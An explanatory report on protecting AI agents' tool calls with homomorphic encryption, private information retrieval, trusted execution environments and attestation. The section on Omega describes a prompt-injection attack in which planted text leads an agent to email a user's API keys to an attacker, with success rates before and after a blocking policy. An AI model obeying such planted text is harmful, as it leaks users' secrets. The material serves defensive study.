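The known remedy is to add fresh random noise to a decrypted result before anyone outside sees it. Li, Micciancio and colleagues showed in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* how to choose how much to add so that the released number reveals almost nothing about the original noise. In the toy version, the clinic might add 21 to 766 and publish $787/256 = 3.07$. The server's equation would then give 674 instead of 13. An attacker could still guess noise this small, so a real system needs much more noise.

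Larger noise gives better security but a less precise result. The noise also has to grow with the number of results the clinic releases, because an attacker can combine them. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that the width of the noise only has to grow with the square root of that number. Under an older analysis, it had to grow in direct proportion. For 10,000 results, the noise now has to be 100 times as wide as for one result instead of 10,000 times, which saves between six and seven bits of precision.

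Adding noise is easy to get wrong because the right amount depends on the computation. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) notes that attackers can get around the protection if the clinic sets the parameters for one computation and the server performs another. OpenFHE, the library behind Li and Tu's prototype, offers the protection in a special mode but not in its default mode. In the special mode, the developer first has to run the computation to estimate its noise, then generate new keys and run it again with the added noise.

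Li and Tu mention neither the attack nor the remedy. The extra noise fits most naturally in step 6, where the local server could add it before the agent receives the score. The agent would then never have the dangerous version without the noise, whatever it did with the result afterwards.

### The steps the draft leaves undefined

Li and Tu have written only "TODO" in some places, including step 6. They also haven't yet defined the local server's response in step 2 or how the clinic delivers its evaluation key before the first call.

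The most serious gap is that the draft doesn't define how to deliver keys. Li and Tu warn that an attacker could replace the clinic's evaluation key with a malicious one. They require authentication to prevent this but don't specify the messages or the signatures. Two developers who followed the draft could therefore build a client and a server that couldn't exchange keys.

The rest of the draft still has some inconsistencies. In the note for step 2, the encrypted image is Base64 text, but in step 1 the local server writes it to files. One description of step 3 includes an identifier for the encryption scheme, but the detailed version omits it because the stored keys already determine the scheme. A client may specify a security level, in which case the server must refuse parameters too weak to meet it.

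## Encrypted lookups: Apple's caller identification and image search

Many tool calls are simpler than classifying a photograph because the tool only has to look something up, but the query can still be sensitive. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026), presented at USENIX's privacy engineering conference, PEPR, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for the weather at their doctor's office. The agent sends the exact coordinates to a weather service, which can then build a record of the person's medical visits. This happens even if the agent runs entirely on the person's own computer.

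The speakers tested a prototype smart-home agent and reported that most of its tool calls leaked personal or sensitive information through their parameters. This finding is preliminary and covers only one prototype. Their published summary doesn't give a percentage or the number of calls, or define what counted as a leak. They also built a filter that makes outgoing requests less specific, but the "significant reduction" in leaks they mention is a target.

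In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B and found that 81–88% of tool calls contained private data the tool didn't need. When they told the models to protect privacy, 36–76% of calls still did. These models are now old, so current agents may do better or worse.

Software can remove data that a tool doesn't need, but a weather service needs some location to give a forecast. *Private information retrieval* (PIR) lets a client fetch an entry from a database without revealing which entry it fetched.

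### Fetching one entry out of four

Suppose the weather service has forecasts for four districts, and the doctor's office is in the third. The client writes a list of *selectors*, with a 1 for the district it wants and a 0 for the others, and encrypts each one separately with homomorphic encryption (HE).

| District | Forecast (°C) | Selector before encryption | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harbour | 14 | 0 | 0 |
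| Old town | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| Airport | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 17 |

The server multiplies each encrypted selector by its own forecast and adds up the results. If $x_i$ is a forecast and $s_i$ a selector, it computes

$$\sum_i x_i \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(s_i) = \mathrm{Enc}\Big(\sum_i x_i s_i\Big) = \mathrm{Enc}(17)$$

The client decrypts the answer and gets 17. HE is randomised, so even two encryptions of 0 look different, and the server can't tell which selector was the 1.

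The server has to include all four districts, because it could safely skip the airport only if it knew that the client didn't want it. According to *VIPIR* (2026), PIR servers must scan the whole database for every query unless the client does extensive preparation in advance. *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (Asi, Boemer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called Pacmann that avoids the full scan, but each client must first stream the entire database and then store 614 MB of data.

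### Arranging a million entries in a square

With a million districts, the client would need to send a million encrypted selectors, which would probably take up more space than the forecasts. The usual remedy is to arrange the entries in a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The client then sends one list of 1,000 selectors for the column, $c$, and another for the row, $r$. If $D_{ij}$ is the forecast in row $i$ and column $j$, the server computes

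$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{1000} D_{ij}\, c_j \qquad \text{and then} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{1000} r_i\, a_i$$

The first step produces an encrypted copy of the correct column, and the second picks the entry in the correct row. The client sends 2,000 selectors, 500 times fewer than before.

The server doesn't do less work, because the first step still involves all million forecasts. The second step also multiplies encrypted numbers by each other, which is much slower than multiplying them by ordinary numbers. Asi and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, measured 2.5 milliseconds for the slower multiplication and 0.02 milliseconds for the faster one.

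Their system packs both lists into a single ciphertext, which the server then expands. This can make queries very small. *Pirouette* (Kang and Schild, 2026) cites 14.8 KB as the smallest query that earlier researchers had reported for a database of about 34 million records.

PIR doesn't necessarily protect the database from the client. According to the documentation for Apple's *Swift Homomorphic Encryption* library, a client may learn entries it didn't ask for. That is harmless if the database holds weather forecasts, but a credit bureau would need symmetric PIR, a stricter variant.

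### Looking up a caller

Live Caller ID Lookup, which Apple introduced in iOS 18, uses PIR to identify unknown callers. When the phone rings, it asks a server run by a caller-identification company who the number belongs to. One of these companies is Truecaller, whose engineers previously had to store a list of numbers on each phone. The list could hold only a small part of a database of billions. Alnaqah (2025), in *How We Made Truecaller Finally Work on iPhone*, explains the new method with a simplified database of eight parts, called *shards*, each with 21 *buckets* of phone numbers:

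1. The phone applies a fixed function to the caller's number to find its shard and bucket, say shard 3 and bucket 11.
2. It creates a list of 21 selectors with a 1 in position 11, and encrypts the list.
3. It sends the encrypted list to the server, along with the shard number in readable form.
4. The server multiplies the selectors by the buckets in shard 3, adds up the results and returns the encrypted sum.
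5. The phone decrypts the contents of bucket 11 and looks for the caller.

The encryption scheme is BFV, which gives exact results, unlike the approximate CKKS. Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi say in *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* that the feature requires settings strong enough to withstand future quantum computers.

The design deliberately reveals the shard number to the server so that the server doesn't have to scan the other seven shards. With eight equal shards, knowing that the caller is in shard 3 rules out seven-eighths of all numbers, which is three bits of information. With 1,024 shards, each search would be faster but would reveal ten bits. The phone chooses the shard by hashing the number, so the shard doesn't correspond to a country or area code.

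PIR also doesn't hide who is asking. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* describes how the phone hides this by sending its request through two relays run by different parties. The first relay removes the phone's IP address and can't see where the request is going.

An ordinary access token would defeat the purpose of the relays by identifying the customer's account. Truecaller instead uses a protocol called Privacy Pass to give customers' phones single-use tokens. When a phone sends a token with a request, the server can check that it issued the token and that the token hasn't been used before, but it can't tell which customer received it. The credential is therefore protected separately from the phone number.

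The phone makes two lookups for each call, one to decide whether to block it and one to find the caller's name. It always makes both so that the server can't learn anything from which lookups the phone makes. Alnaqah calls a response within 100 milliseconds "a realistic goal" if the server keeps its shards in memory, but doesn't report a measured time.

### Finding a landmark in a photo

Enhanced Visual Search lets people search their photos for landmarks such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A photo rarely matches Apple's records exactly, so the server finds the most similar entry using a method called private nearest neighbour search.

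A model on the phone looks for a part of the photo that may contain a landmark and turns it into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The phone rounds these numbers to 8 bits, encrypts them with BFV, and sends them to the server, while the photo stays on the phone. The server compares the encrypted embedding with those of known landmarks by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the products. It returns encrypted scores and a list of candidate names, and the phone picks the best match.

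Here too, the server searches only one shard. The phone has a small file that describes the centre of each shard, so it can choose the closest one and send its number unencrypted. But these shards group similar landmarks together, so the server can learn something about the photo from the number. For example, one shard might consist mostly of Gothic churches.

Apple obscures this leak in several ways:

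- The phone sends fake searches of random shards along with the real ones.
- It sends them at random times, so their order and timing give nothing away.
- A relay run by another company removes the IP address.
- In the design by Asi and colleagues, the phone uses new encryption keys for each search, because a repeated key would link the searches to each other.

The last measure makes each request much larger, because the phone has to send new evaluation keys with every search, and these keys make up most of the request. The draft MCP extension reuses stored keys instead.

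Differential privacy puts a limit on what the server can learn from the shard numbers. Let $L$ and $L'$ be two possible versions of a user's photo library, and let $S$ be any set of observations the server might make. Then

$$\Pr[S \mid L] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[S \mid L'] + \delta$$

Apple uses $\varepsilon = 0.8$, so anything the server sees is at most about 2.2 times as likely with one library as with the other, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. If the server's operator thought there was a 1% chance that a library contained photos of a certain clinic, the searches could raise that to about 2.2%. Apple's research page gives $\delta$ as $10^{-6}$, but *Apple's Deployment of Homomorphic Encryption at Scale* (Rishi and Mughees, 2025) gives a much stricter $10^{-9}$.

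### What Apple's search costs

Rishi and Mughees write that Apple didn't put the landmark index on each phone because it would take up too much storage. An index of 5 million entries would take up 1.2 GB, and one of 500 million would take up 120 GB. Apple wanted to use only a few megabytes of storage and less than a megabyte of data per search. It also wanted the servers to handle tens of thousands of searches per second.

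Asi and colleagues compared their design, Wally, with two other private search systems on 3.2 million text documents. The quality score has a maximum of 1 and is higher when the right document appears nearer the top of the results.

| System | Data per search | Searches per second | Storage on device | Quality score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wally, searching one shard | 0.56 MB | 25,974 | 0.04 MB | 0.12 |
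| Wally, searching five shards | 2.6 MB | 6,667 | 0.04 MB | 0.18 |
| Tiptoe | 17.4 MB | 909 | 0.61 MB | 0.11 |
| Pacmann | 61.6 MB | 34,482 | 614 MB | 0.26 |

Tiptoe encrypts everything and scans the whole database, so it reveals nothing about the search. Wally is somewhat less private but handles nearly 29 times as many searches.

The researchers timed Wally on one processor core and calculated what 10,000 cores could do. They estimated Tiptoe's figures without running the full system, and took Pacmann's from its own paper. None of these figures was measured on Apple's live service.

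The number of fake searches is also in doubt. For 256 shards and 500,000 users, the paper's formula gives around a hundred fake searches per user in each period, but the results list an average of 0.3. If the formula is right, the resources needed for the stated level of privacy would be far greater than the table shows. More users would reduce them, because the number of fake searches each phone needs is inversely proportional to the number of users.

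### Why these systems are only partial evidence for agents

Live Caller ID Lookup and Enhanced Visual Search are device features, not agent tools, because no language model decides when to use them or writes their parameters. Apple's *Verify identity and establish trust* describes how other developers can use the same relays, tokens and PIR, but for identifying callers and filtering web addresses.

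Apple's features are still good evidence that HE can serve narrow lookups at scale. Rishi and Mughees report that they run on more than a billion devices, though they don't say how many lookups those devices make. The server's task is much easier than that of the MCP extension's prototype, which runs a whole neural network on encrypted data. In Enhanced Visual Search, the phone runs the neural network on the unencrypted photo, and the server only compares the result with a list. A skin classifier could work like this only if its owner let the clinic run most of the network itself.

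An agent's later actions could also reveal what a private lookup hid. If it uses PIR to fetch the weather at the doctor's office and then orders a taxi there, the taxi company gets the address. Apple's library documentation also warns developers not to send the server any information about decrypted results, because doing so could expose the secret key. A phone feature with a fixed sequence of steps can follow that rule more easily than an agent that uses each result to decide what to do next.

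### Newer PIR systems

PIR has become much faster on ordinary servers. *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators* (Kim, 2026) presents AltoPIR, which answers many clients' queries together so that the server reads the database from memory once for the whole group. It uses the matrix multiplication circuits in recent Intel server processors. Kim compared it with earlier systems on a 1 GB database of 32 KB records.

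| System | Upload | Download | Time for one query on one core | Queries per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InsPIRe | 392 KB | 96 KB | 315 ms | 28.3 |
| Valar | 280 KB | 152 KB | 205 ms | 57.3 |
| ReinsPIRe | 270 KB | 94 KB | 155 ms | 83.2 |
| AltoPIR | 192 KB | 112 KB | 123 ms | 2,013 |

The last column is for a 16-core processor with many queries waiting. AltoPIR is only slightly faster than ReinsPIRe for a single query on one core, so most of its advantage comes from handling queries together. On an 8 GB database, its rate falls to 492 queries per second because it has more to scan.

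A million forecasts of 1 KB each would also total about 1 GB, so a private weather lookup could transfer roughly 300 KB of data and take a fraction of a second. The service would have to prepare the database again whenever the forecasts changed. AltoPIR took 13.4 seconds to prepare 1 GB, which is acceptable for hourly updates.

Kim also tested a lookup that agents often need. The database contained 21 million Wikipedia passages in 262,144 groups, and the client privately fetched the group closest to a question so that a language model could read the best passages. With 64 questions arriving at once, retrieval over a simulated mobile connection took 1.0 second, compared with 13.2 to 15.1 seconds for the earlier systems. Like most PIR systems, AltoPIR assumes an honest-but-curious server, so it doesn't guarantee that the passages are genuine.

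### Simpler ways to ask about the weather

For the weather query, the agent may not need PIR at all. The table compares it with simpler measures.

| What the agent does | What the weather service still learns |
|---|---|
| Sends exact coordinates | The place, the time and the sender's IP address |
| Sends only the city | The city, the time and the IP address |
| Downloads a whole region on a schedule | The region and the IP address |
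| Sends exact coordinates through a relay | The place and the time |
| Uses PIR | The time and the IP address |
| Uses PIR through a relay | The time of a lookup by an unknown person |

Sending only the city is the easiest change, and the forecast will usually be just as useful. It works less well in a village with one clinic, and a series of cities can still reveal that someone is travelling. ToolMinimize can automatically remove, generalise, replace or shorten a parameter. Li and Xu point out that ordinary filters for personal data miss details such as "Memorial Sloan Kettering", the name of a cancer hospital, which suggests a diagnosis. In tests with live models, their software removed 85.1–95.6% of the unnecessary private data when an additional language model judged which details a task needed.

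Caching hides more, because the service wouldn't learn which town the user asked about or when, as long as the agent downloaded forecasts on a schedule and not in response to each question. Forecasts for 1,000 towns at 1 KB each would take up only 1 MB, so the agent could download them all every hour and find the right one locally. Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi note that sending everyone the whole database is practical only if it is small and doesn't change often.

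A relay hides the IP address but leaves the question readable. If the agent asks for the weather at the user's home every morning, the coordinates may identify the user. An API key would also identify the account, unless the weather service accepted anonymous tokens like Truecaller's. The relay and the service could also combine their records to work out who asked what.

With any of these measures, the agent still needs the coordinates of the doctor's office. If it gets them by sending the address to an online map, the map company learns the location that the measures hide from the weather service.

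PIR is more useful when the database is too large to download and an approximate query wouldn't return the needed answer. A phone number can't be made approximate the way a location can be reduced to a city, because the lookup has to return the name of one particular caller. Services that check whether a password has leaked do use an approximate query, the first part of the password's hash, but Kim notes that even this helps an attacker guess the password. Kim's PIR version searches 2.07 billion leaked passwords in an 11 GB database without revealing any part of the hash.

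## Omega: running agents inside protected virtual machines

Private lookups require little computation on the server, but an agent has to run a large language model and call tools in an unpredictable order. Homomorphic encryption is far too slow for that. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is much faster because the software inside it works on decrypted data.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called Omega. It runs many agents in one *confidential virtual machine* (CVM), which is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE, and connects the CVM to a protected graphics processor (GPU) that runs the language model. The paper assumes that an attacker controls the hypervisor, the network and the storage, but it excludes physical attacks, attacks that only stop the service, and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing.

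If the clinic ran its agent on Omega, the model would run inside the protected system too, so no outside model provider would receive the photograph or the patient number. The clinic would need a model it can load there, such as the open-weight models in the researchers' tests.

### Memory that the hypervisor can't read

Omega uses SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors that Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A small security processor on the same chip generates a separate encryption key for each CVM and loads it into the memory controller, where the hypervisor can't read it. The memory controller encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The CPU cores still work on plain text, but a hypervisor that reads the CVM's memory gets only ciphertext.

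Encryption alone isn't enough, because the hypervisor decides which physical memory the CVM uses. If the agent removes an address from the list of people it may email, a hypervisor that kept a copy of the old encrypted page could put it back, and the CVM would decrypt it correctly and go on using the old list.

SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which machine owns each 4-kilobyte page and the address where the page belongs. The hardware stops the hypervisor from writing to pages the CVM owns. If the hypervisor substitutes a different page, the CVM gets an error when it next uses that address, and should then shut down.

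The hypervisor can still see when the CVM pauses and which pages it uses. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and researchers have used such repetitions to infer what a CVM was processing. Recent AMD processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

### Three privilege levels in one machine

The simplest design would give each agent its own CVM. But an AMD server can run only about 500 CVMs at once, and each took about 18 seconds to start in Bodea and colleagues' measurements. Forough and colleagues add that AMD's CVMs can't share memory confidentially, because each has a different key.

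Omega instead puts all the agents in one CVM and uses *privilege levels* to protect the software that supervises them. Each page of memory has separate permissions for each level. Software can grant permissions to a less privileged level but can't increase its own. AMD provides four levels, and Omega's design uses three.

| Level | What runs there | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most privileged) | A small trusted monitor | Sets the other levels' permissions and measures the software they load |
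| 1 | The agent platform and orchestrator | Handles the network, storage and GPU, and checks tool calls |
| 2 | The agents and the language model service | Carry out the user's task |

An agent at level 2 has no network connection of its own, so level 1 must send each tool call. That would make level 1 a good place for a credential vault, which could add the clinic's token after the agent writes the call.

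The agents all run at the same level, so these permissions don't separate them from each other. The software at level 1 separates them by giving each agent its own view of memory, much as an ordinary operating system separates programs. A serious bug at level 1 could therefore expose every agent in the machine, whereas separate CVMs would probably limit the damage to one agent.

### The protected link to the GPU

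SEV-SNP doesn't protect a GPU's memory. Data is also exposed on its way there, because devices can't normally read a CVM's private memory, so the CVM has to copy the data into a shared buffer. Without more protection, the cloud company could read the patient's details in either place.

Omega uses the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 GPU. Before using the GPU, level 1 checks a signed statement about the GPU's identity, firmware and security features. The CVM and the GPU then set up an encrypted connection using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) standard. They verify each other's certificates and agree on temporary keys, which encrypt everything that passes through the shared buffer. The GPU decrypts the data only inside its own protected memory, and it rejects requests from outside this connection, including those from the hypervisor.

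### How the clinic checks the machine before releasing a token

Before the clinic sends its access token, its software can check the machine by remote attestation, which takes six steps:

1. The clinic's software sends Omega a new nonce.
2. The security processor looks up the *measurement* of the code, a hash that it computed while the CVM was starting.
3. Omega creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the CVM. It then asks the security processor for a report containing the measurement, the nonce, a hash of the new public key and a hash of the GPU's own attestation report.
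4. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets built into the chip.
5. The clinic's software checks the signature and the contents of the report.
6. If everything matches, the software encrypts the token so that only the CVM can decrypt it, and sends it.

The measurement in step 2 depends on every page of memory that the security processor loads at the start. In slightly simplified form, it updates the hash $d$ for each page as follows:

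$$d_i = \mathrm{SHA384}\big(d_{i-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{SHA384}(p_i) \,\|\, a_i \,\|\, t_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the content of the page, $a_i$ is its address, and $t_i$ is its type and permissions. Each hash includes the previous one, so the final value changes if anyone alters a single byte or loads the pages in a different order.

This measurement doesn't cover software that the CVM loads later. In Omega, the hardware measures the level 0 monitor. The monitor then has the firmware and the level 1 software measured as they load, and stops the start-up if a hash is wrong. Omega sends these additional measurements to the clinic with the signed report.

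In step 5, the clinic's software follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signing key to AMD's root certificate. It should already have its own copy of the root certificate, because an attacker could supply a fake one over the network. A valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, so the software must also check that:

- the measurement matches the version of Omega it expects
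- the nonce is the one it just sent
- the chip's firmware isn't an old version with known flaws
- debugging is off, since a debug mode could expose the CVM's memory.

For step 6, Omega uses a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The CVM has a secret number $a$ and has already sent the public key $A = g^a \bmod p$, where $g$ and $p$ are public numbers. The clinic picks its own secret $b$ and sends $B = g^b \bmod p$. Both can now compute the same value:

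$$k = B^a \bmod p = A^b \bmod p$$

The cloud company sees $A$ and $B$ but can't feasibly work out $k$. The clinic uses a key derived from $k$ to encrypt the token and its later requests.

The report must include the hash of the public key. Without it, the cloud company could forward a genuine report from an Omega machine but replace $A$ with its own public key. The clinic would accept the report and then encrypt its token for the cloud company. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that, in general, a client must link what it learns from attestation to the endpoint that will receive its data.

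Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols, to verify that a user who completes platform attestation shares a secret key with a valid Omega machine. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are trustworthy and covers a model of the protocol, not the prototype's code.

Even a perfect check leaves some risks. Asad and colleagues point out that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is secure, or that nobody has broken into the CVM since it started. The clinic also has to trust AMD's chips and firmware. Researchers have exploited a chain of firmware flaws in the first generation of SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret used to derive the signing keys, which let them forge attestation reports. An attacker with physical access to the server may also be able to break the protection.

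Attestation protects the token on its way into the CVM and while it is there, but the CVM still has to send a bearer token to the classifier with each call. A DPoP token would be safer, because the CVM could create the private key itself and never reveal it.

### Reusing measurements between tasks

A full attestation covers the CVM, the GPU, the model and the agent's code, and repeating it for every task would be slow. Most of these parts stay the same between tasks, so Omega measures them once and stores the results in protected memory. Bodea and colleagues call this *differential attestation*.

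The first time someone runs an application, Omega loads the agent's code, the model and the agent's policy from a registry and measures each one. For each task after that, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements and a new nonce from the user. The user can then check which model and code produced the answer without Omega hashing the whole model again.

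In the tests, attestation took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model and 1.6 seconds for the agent. A first task that needed all three would take about 25 seconds longer. Measuring the user's input and the result added about 0.2 seconds. The model probably takes longest because Omega must hash all its weights, so a larger model would take longer.

### Stopping an agent from emailing API keys

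Hardware isolation doesn't stop a prompt injection, because the confidential virtual machine (CVM) will run a harmful tool call just as it runs any other. Omega therefore checks each tool call against a policy.

In one of the researchers' attacks, the user asks the agent to show them their API keys, which are in a file called `api.txt`. Planted text tells the agent to email the contents of that file to an attacker. The model obeys and calls the email tool. A simplified rule against this, in Omega's policy language, might look like this:

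```text
email_allowlist := ["reception@clinic.example"]

allow_email :- functionIs("send_email")
               ∧ argumentIs(recipient)
               ∧ isInList(argVal(recipient), email_allowlist)
```

The agent can't contact the mail server directly, so its call goes to the policy engine at level 1. The engine reads the recipient's address from the call, finds that it isn't on the list, and returns an error to the agent instead of sending the email. The engine is ordinary software outside the model's context, so the planted text can't change the rule.

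A rule can also restrict which files an agent opens, limit how often it calls a tool, or require the user's approval. Omega blocks any tool that the policy doesn't mention. But if the policy also allowed the agent to open any web page, the attacker could have it send the keys out in a web address, and the email rule wouldn't prevent it.

The researchers tested five kinds of attack, each with 20 user prompts and simulated tools. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, averaged over ten runs with OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B.

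| Attack | Without a policy | With Omega's policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Send private data, such as API keys, to an attacker | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | 0% |
| Open a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Change the amount of a payment | 100% | 0%, if the user notices and refuses |

The researchers wrote a policy for each attack they already knew about. The results are good evidence that the engine enforces its rules, but they don't show that a clinic would think of the right rules in advance. Stopping the last attack also depends on the user spotting the wrong amount before approving the payment.

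Blocking an attack doesn't always mean the user's task gets done. Without planted text, GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts. Planted text reduced that to 71.2%, and the policy raised it only to 81%. For a much smaller DeepSeek model, the rate fell from 76% to 18.3% with planted text, and the policy raised it to 27.3%. An error message from the policy engine sometimes leads the model to return to the user's task, but the planted text is still in its context.

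The check itself took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response.

### Speed, and what the prototype left out

Bodea and colleagues ran the main speed test on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as managing shopping orders on realistic websites. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The test compared Omega with three setups that were more conventional and ran each agent in its own container or virtual machine.

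| Setup compared with Omega | GPU protection | Omega's latency per turn |
|---|---|---:|
| A separate CVM for each agent | On | 5–20% lower |
| A separate ordinary virtual machine for each agent | Off | 7% higher on average |
| A separate container for each agent | Off | 36% higher on average |

The comparison with separate CVMs is the fairest because both setups protect the agents and the GPU. Omega's advantage comes from starting agents faster, in about a tenth of a second, and from letting them exchange messages three to seven times as fast through shared memory instead of a network connection.

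The other two comparisons show how much speed a company would lose by switching from an unprotected setup. Some of that loss comes from GPU protection, which mostly delays the start of the model's answer. In a separate test, the first piece of the answer arrived after 31 milliseconds with Omega and 23 milliseconds in an ordinary virtual machine, but the overall output rate differed by less than 3%.

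Omega's latency figures leave out the time needed for these measurements of the model, the code and each task.

A more serious limitation is that the tested prototype lacked both the separation between privilege levels and the checks on software during start-up. The researchers estimated how much time the separation would add from a small experiment in which a switch between levels took about 0.01 milliseconds. An agent makes three calls to the platform at the start and two per turn, and each call requires two switches. A five-turn task would therefore need 26 switches, which would take about a quarter of a millisecond. They estimated the total added time at 0.005–0.03% of a task's duration.

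Even if the real slowdown were several times the estimate, it would hardly matter. But nobody has tested whether the separation would hold against an attack, because the prototype didn't include it. An agent that exploited a bug in the prototype's Linux kernel might have been able to change the policy engine.

### Where Omega's protection ends

Omega protects the photograph only until the agent sends it to an ordinary classifier, whose operator and cloud host can still read it. The agent's cloud company can't read the photograph, but Forough and colleagues note that it may see which tools an agent contacts, when, and how many rounds a task takes. If the clinic's agent contacts a skin classifier and then a cancer hospital's booking system, that pattern alone suggests a diagnosis.

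Bodea and colleagues also list attestation of tools and MCP servers among Omega's defences, for example against a server impersonating a legitimate one. But the differential attestation they describe covers Omega's own components, the agent, the model and the user's input. It includes no step for obtaining a hardware report from a remote tool. They left impersonation out of their attack tests because they expected the design to prevent it. Forough and colleagues nevertheless cite those tests as evidence that tool servers are easy to impersonate without attestation.

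### If the tool runs in a TEE too

If the classifier ran in its own CVM, the clinic's agent could attest it in the same way and send the photograph only if the report was satisfactory. The classifier's cloud host then couldn't read the photograph. The classifier's operator couldn't read it either, as long as the attested code didn't save it or send it anywhere.

Unlike with homomorphic encryption, the classifier could run its normal neural network on the decrypted image. In exchange, the clinic would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the classifier's code.

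To judge the code, the clinic needs a measurement to compare with the report. Such a measurement is fairly easy to get if the code is public. Archestra's *co browser attestable mcp server* describes an open-source MCP server that runs in a TEE and sends its attestation in a certificate while it sets up the TLS connection. The client can check the certificate before it sends any data. Anyone can build the same code and confirm that it has the same measurement, as long as the build always produces identical files.

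A company that sells a skin classifier may not want to publish its code. The clinic could then rely on an auditor who has inspected the program and signed its measurement. Every update would change the measurement, so the auditor would have to approve each new version.

If the TLS connection ends at a gateway, the clinic's software is connected to the gateway, not the attested classifier. The clinic could encrypt the photograph with the classifier's attested key, but then the gateway couldn't inspect it, as with identity-based encryption.

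Alternatively, the gateway could run in a TEE, as the *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* gateway does. cMCP includes its code and policy in its attestation report, so a client can check which rules it will apply. The tool remains outside the gateway's TEE. The Agentic AI Foundation also cautions that attestation proves which policy the gateway measured, but not that it is the right policy.

The classifier may also send the photograph to another service, such as a third company's vision model, and the clinic then needs to know whether that service runs in a TEE as well. The attested code could check this before sending anything, and the clinic could confirm that the code includes this check. Forough and colleagues found no complete method for attesting a whole chain of agents and tools, and no standard way for a client to verify that an MCP server runs in a TEE.

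Attestation when a connection opens also doesn't show that each later call is appropriate. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) proposes a check immediately before a remote tool runs. The request must come with an access token, proof of who sent it, the result of an attestation check, and a *lease* that limits the tool, the operation and the parameters. The full system blocked all six kinds of misuse tested, such as running tools in the wrong order, while versions with fewer checks blocked only some.

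### Attested admission based on signatures alone

Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes an extension to MCP whose name suggests hardware attestation. In fact, it relies only on digital signatures. A tool server publishes a short signed document about itself, which the agent's software checks before it makes any calls. For the clinic's classifier, the document might look like this:

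```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "skin-tool.example",
  "publisher": "skin-tool-company",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "PHI",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["skin-tool.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "health-auditor-2026",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

"PHI" stands for protected health information, and the clearance means that the signer has approved the server for such data. The clinic's software has a fixed list of signers and the clearances each may grant. It checks that the signer is on the list and may grant this clearance, that the signer's key hasn't expired, and that the signature is valid. It also checks that the clearance is high enough and that the document is for this server's address.

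The document contains no measurement of the server's code and no report from a chip. If the classifier's company replaced its program with one that copied every photograph, the old document would still be valid. The cloud host could also still read the photographs.

The proposal does help against a prompt injection that directs the agent to an attacker's "classifier", an attack TLS can't prevent. The clinic's software would refuse to connect because no trusted signer had approved that server.

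Metere also gives each approved server a fixed list of permitted tools. An agent with access to Gmail might be able to search messages but not delete them, even if the server offers a deletion tool.

Metere, whose company Enclawed makes the software, had a language model invent 27,025 different tool names to try to get past the list, and forge 14,378 documents. The software rejected all of them, which was almost guaranteed because it accepts only exact names and the model didn't have a trusted signer's private key. A smaller set of attack tests was more informative. It revealed that an earlier version didn't check which server a document belonged to, and Metere fixed the flaw.

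The proposal doesn't yet include a way to cancel a document quickly if a signer's key leaks. It also doesn't cover a server that changes what an approved tool does after the agent connects.

Signatures and hardware attestation would work well together. If the signed document also contained the approved code's measurement, the clinic could compare it with the measurement in a hardware report from the classifier. The signature would show that an auditor had approved that version of the code, and the report would show that the classifier had started with it inside a TEE.

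## TEE.fail: reading secrets from protected memory with physical access

The clinic can rely on an attestation report only if nobody has stolen the key that signs it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed how to steal such keys from fully updated Intel servers. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

The attacker installs an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, to record the traffic between the module and the processor. For protected memory, this traffic is all ciphertext. Earlier researchers had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment.

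The attacker also needs control of the operating system, because the interposer covers only part of the server's memory. Chuang and colleagues changed the operating system so that it placed the data they wanted in that part. An outsider who gets into a server room therefore can't do much alone, but a cloud technician with administrator access or the server's owner could carry out the attack.

### Recognising repeated values in encrypted memory

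The attack works because these servers use *deterministic* memory encryption. The ciphertext $c$ depends only on the key $K$, the memory address $a$ and the content $m$:

$$c = E_K(a, m)$$

Randomised encryption would give a new ciphertext for each write. The table shows the difference for three writes to one address, with made-up ciphertexts.

| Content | Deterministic encryption | Randomised encryption |
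|---|---|---|
| `0000` | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| `ffff` | `a934` | `a934` |
| `0000` | `7c1e` | `52d0` |

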